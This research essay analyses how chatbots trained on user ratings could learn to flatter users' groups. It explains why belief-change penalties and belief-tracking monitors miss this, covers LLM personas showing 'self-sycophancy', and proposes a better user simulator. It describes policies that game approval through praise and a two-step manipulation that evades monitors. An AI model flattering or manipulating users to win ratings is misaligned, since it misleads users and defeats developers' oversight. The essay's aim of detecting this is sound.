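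In the model by Chandra and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot chooses the report that most increases the user's belief in what she has just said, so validating her means changing her belief. Every reply reports a piece of evidence, so the chatbot cannot offer praise such as "Environmentalists watched this industry when nobody else would." The model also counts users as harmed only if they become at least 99% sure of something false. Even if a user could hear such praise every day, she would not count as harmed if she remained 80% sure of her opinion.

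Some researchers have suggested preventing manipulation by keeping recommenders myopic, so that they can't learn to change a user now to get more clicks later. This wouldn't prevent identity affirmation, because a compliment raises the user's rating immediately.

### How a penalty on belief change helps the empty reply

The three invented replies to the campaigner's question show how this could mislead a developer. Reply A raised the campaigner's estimate that storage is safe from 20% to 35%, B lowered it to 10%, and C left it unchanged. To discourage manipulation, the developer might subtract four times the change in her belief.

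| Reply | Penalty | g = 0, before | g = 0, after | g = 1, before | g = 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: corrects her | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| B: selected evidence | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C: praises campaigners, no claim | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If g is 1, the penalty increases C's lead over B from 0.2 to 0.6. Under the ideal-case training rule with β at 5, this raises C's share of replies from about 73% to about 95%. The penalty also reduces how much group loyalty C needs to overtake B, lowering the threshold for g from 0.71 to 0.14. The penalty is largest for the correction because, in this example, the truth changes her belief more than the slanted evidence does.

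If the simulated campaigner has a g of 0, praise earns nothing extra, and B still comes first after the penalty, with 0.4 against 0.3 for C. The developer therefore can't see whether a policy would learn to rely on praise. She may reasonably think she has dealt with the main risk, because she sees a policy that tries to mislead users and a penalty that halves its reward for doing so.

If real campaigners have a g of 1, training on their ratings after release will favour C. Monitoring users' beliefs wouldn't detect this, because C doesn't change them. This monitoring failure is separate from the failure in the simulation. With a realistic g, the simulation would reveal C before release, but a monitor that tracks only beliefs would still read zero. A monitor that counted compliments to users' groups could catch C after release even if the simulation had missed it.

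A heavier penalty makes the result harder to interpret. If the developer subtracts more than five times the change in belief, C beats B even when g is 0, simply because C leaves her belief unchanged. She might then take it for harmless caution.

She could instead measure the distance from the belief that the campaigner would hold after an honest answer, which is 35% here. A then has no penalty, B loses 1.0 and C loses 0.6. A comes first if g is 0, but if g is 1, C still leads A by 0.5 to 0.1, and the developer would have to raise the multiplier from 4 to about 6.7 for A to catch up. This change counts leaving someone uninformed as an effect of the chatbot, and it is probably the easiest improvement to make. But the developer has to decide what an honest answer is and how far it should move people, and Carroll and colleagues introduced safe shifts partly to avoid saying which changes are good.

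### Could existing simulators be extended?

People who build these simulations could say that modeling users' trust in a source would fill the gap. Sparr's simulated users already have a similar state, which starts at zero, grows as they click on articles and makes later articles change their beliefs more. It doesn't affect whether they click, but it would be easy to let praise increase trust and trust increase ratings. A policy could then learn to praise users, and a monitor that tracked trust would detect the change.

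That would work if the campaigner values praise as a sign that the chatbot is reliable, but not if she merely enjoys it, because her rating would then rise while her trust stayed the same. Penalising changes in trust would also penalise a chatbot most for contradicting her. In the earlier Bayesian example, an unwelcome answer lowered her trust from 50% to 34%, while one agreeable answer or one compliment raised it only to 60%.

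Another possible defence is that affirmation will change beliefs if it goes on long enough, so a long enough simulation would detect it. This could well be true. If the drift towards convenient preferences also applies to praise, a campaigner who is praised a lot will come to want more praise. Suppose g rises from 1 to 1.5. Her approval of C is then 1.5 by her current preferences and 1.1 by her initial ones, and the distance reflects the 0.4 difference.

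However, there is little evidence for such a drift. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, validation without facts did not detectably make people's attitudes more extreme, but each conversation was short, and slow changes are easy to miss. If praise lowered the campaigner's estimate by a tenth of a point per conversation, it would take 100 conversations to match what B does in one, and the chatbot would get good ratings throughout.

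### Language models that play partisans

A more promising defence of simulated users is that developers no longer need to write equations for their behaviour, because they can have a language model play an environmental campaigner. The model was trained on a great deal of text by and about environmentalists, so it may already be able to imitate how they react to praise.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested whether such personas respond to new information as people do. At America in One Room, a 2019 event, 526 registered voters answered the same questions before and after receiving balanced briefings on five policy areas. Wali and Tayyab gave five language models the briefings and questions, along with personas based on the participants' party, age, income and ten other attributes. The table shows how answers to five questions about the opposing party changed, on a scale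 from 0 to 10. A positive number means hostility increased.

| Who answered | Change after the briefing |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

People became slightly less hostile. GPT-5.1's Democratic, Republican and independent personas all became more hostile, and DeepSeek's hardly changed. The other three models' personas became less hostile, but their change was about five to seven times as large as people's. GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction to people on four of the five questions about the other party, compared with 12 of 47 questions about policy, but this difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

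Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas both became 0.75 points less hostile. These articles gave simulated Democrats no evidence about Republicans, so their warmer views evidently did not come from weighing evidence.

Wali and Tayyab call the problem "self-sycophancy", meaning that a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from what it has read. In a follow-up that named the parties, GPT-5.1 personas became more hostile to the other party (+0.24) and much less critical of their own (−1.09), while Gemini personas did the reverse (−0.34 and +0.42). They interpret Gemini's pattern as favouritism towards one's own side. That interpretation is hard to follow if the scoring was the same, because Gemini's personas would then have agreed more with criticism of their own party. Either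 way, the two models behave differently when they play the same people.

The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. The participants also took part in moderated discussions and heard from competing experts, whereas in the main test the models only read the briefings. People who only read might have become more hostile too, as GPT-5.1's personas did. But this difference makes it harder to explain why three models moved much further than people did, since the models received less. The study covers one American event, and all five models are fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

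The study measured opinions, not ratings, so it doesn't show how a persona would rate a compliment. But if a model uses a stereotype of environmentalists to answer survey questions, it may well use the same stereotype to rate replies and give five stars to anything that praises the movement. The value of g would then reflect the model's idea of what partisans are like, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini might produce quite different values.

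Prompting doesn't reliably solve this. When Wali and Tayyab let GPT-5.1 personas see one another's responses, the personas moved in the wrong direction on 20% of questions about the other party, down from 80%. But the same change increased Gemini's overshoot from a factor of 6.5 to 18.

Training a model specifically to play users may not solve the problem either. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains one to play customers who show one of 13 assigned behaviours, which can involve asking for something that company policy forbids. An AI judge rewards the model mainly for showing the right behaviour at the right time. A developer could add "likes to hear her group praised" to the list and get a convincing character, but still wouldn't know how much real campaigners reward such praise.

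### A minimum repair

To reveal identity affirmation, a simulated campaigner needs a state that records whether she has her group in mind, since she doesn't always. She may ask about waste storage as a campaigner one day and as a nurse the next. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that identity should be a state that the situation activates instead of a fixed trait in a written profile. They prove, under two assumptions, that no fixed persona can reproduce how a particular person's changes in behaviour between situations differ from those typical of people with the same profile.

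The proposed alternative is reasonable but unproven. The program stores several identities for each person and picks one to suit the situation before the language model responds. On a collection of Reddit posts, this matched how much real people vary between situations more closely than fixed personas did, for all five personality traits tested. It did less well on a survey about recruiting patients for clinical trials, where it didn't reproduce the main finding that the best theme for an advertisement depends on how much a person trusts the healthcare system.

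Let m, between 0 and 1, measure how much the campaigner has her group in mind. Her feedback rule could then be

approval = usefulness + agreement + m × (g × affirmation − h × threat)

where threat is how much a reply sounds like an attack on the group, and h is how much she minds. (The rule also needs a term for personal praise, or g will absorb the effect of ordinary compliments.)

Suppose g is 1. When m is 0.2, B scores 0.82 and C scores 0.46, so praising environmentalists isn't worthwhile. When m is 0.9, B scores 0.89 and C scores 1.02. A policy that looks ahead could gain by first reminding the campaigner that she is one and then praising campaigners. If the simulation included m, a developer could detect this two-step strategy and could also monitor m itself, which the chatbot would have raised from 0.2 to 0.9 while the campaigner's estimate stayed at 20%.

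*Learning to Make Friends* (2025) gives simulated social-media users a reward that depends on how emotionally supportive the messages they receive are. This reward covers support in general, so a study of group identity would need to score praise for the person and praise for the group separately.

Affirmation and threat should have separate weights because they call for different remedies. Suppose the campaigner cares little for praise (g = 0.1) but strongly dislikes slights (h = 1), and always has her group in mind. The correction scores 0.1 and C scores 0.38. If the developer rewords the correction so that it no longer sounds like an attack, its score rises to 0.4, just above C's. If the campaigner loved praise instead, rewording wouldn't be enough, and the developer would have to stop rewarding the compliments.

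The campaigner also needs an audience of other simulated people who can see what she reads or how she rates it. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey, describes simulated social-media users who receive messages from their neighbours and whose reward can include a term for the neighbourhood. A developer could train one policy on private ratings and another on ratings that fellow campaigners can see. If only the second learned to praise environmentalists, the risk would lie mostly in group chats and shared conversations. Only an experiment on people can show whether they behave this way, because the simulation's author decides how much the audience matters.

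The same is true of g. Existing chat logs may not be enough to estimate it, because replies that praise a group often agree with its members too. If every reply in the data scored 0.5 on both agreement and affirmation, a weight of 1 on each would predict the same ratings as a weight of 2 on agreement and 0 on affirmation. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar problem, that different preferences can produce identical choices. The experiment proposed earlier avoids the problem with chat logs by varying praise separately from agreement.

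They should then test g on people whose ratings they didn't use to estimate it. If the simulation predicts those ratings no better with g than without it, they can drop g. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong choice rule made their model worse at predicting choices, so poor predictions would be a sign that something is missing, though they wouldn't show what.

### The danger of a badly chosen g

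A policy will exploit whatever the simulated user rewards, whether or not real people reward it too. Suppose g is 1 in the simulation but 0.05 among real campaigners. The policy learns to give reply C, which real campaigners would score at 0.34, lower than even the correction, at about 0.39. The developer has made the chatbot worse and may also tell the public that campaigners are easy to flatter.

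The formula encourages exaggeration because doubling the praise always doubles the approval. A policy trained on it would fill its replies with praise for environmentalists that any real campaigner would find ridiculous. Each extra compliment should therefore add less approval than the one before, and at some point start to reduce it.

Setting g too low gives false reassurance, and giving every simulated user the correct average can too. If 2% of users have a g of 1 and the rest have a g of 0, the average is 0.02, and a simulation that uses this average for everyone will never favour C. But Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to treat 2% of users differently when it could identify them. Simulated users therefore need to vary as much as real ones.

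A value of g that makes simulated campaigners realistic also creates a risk, because a policy trained on them to maximise approval could learn how to win approval from real campaigners. Developers should use the repaired simulator to test policies, and should not release any policy they trained in it to maximise approval.

They can also run the simulation at many values of g and report where the favoured reply changes. With the three replies and the original penalty on belief change, it switches from B to C when g passes 0.14. An experiment then only needs to be precise enough to show whether real campaigners are above or below that value.
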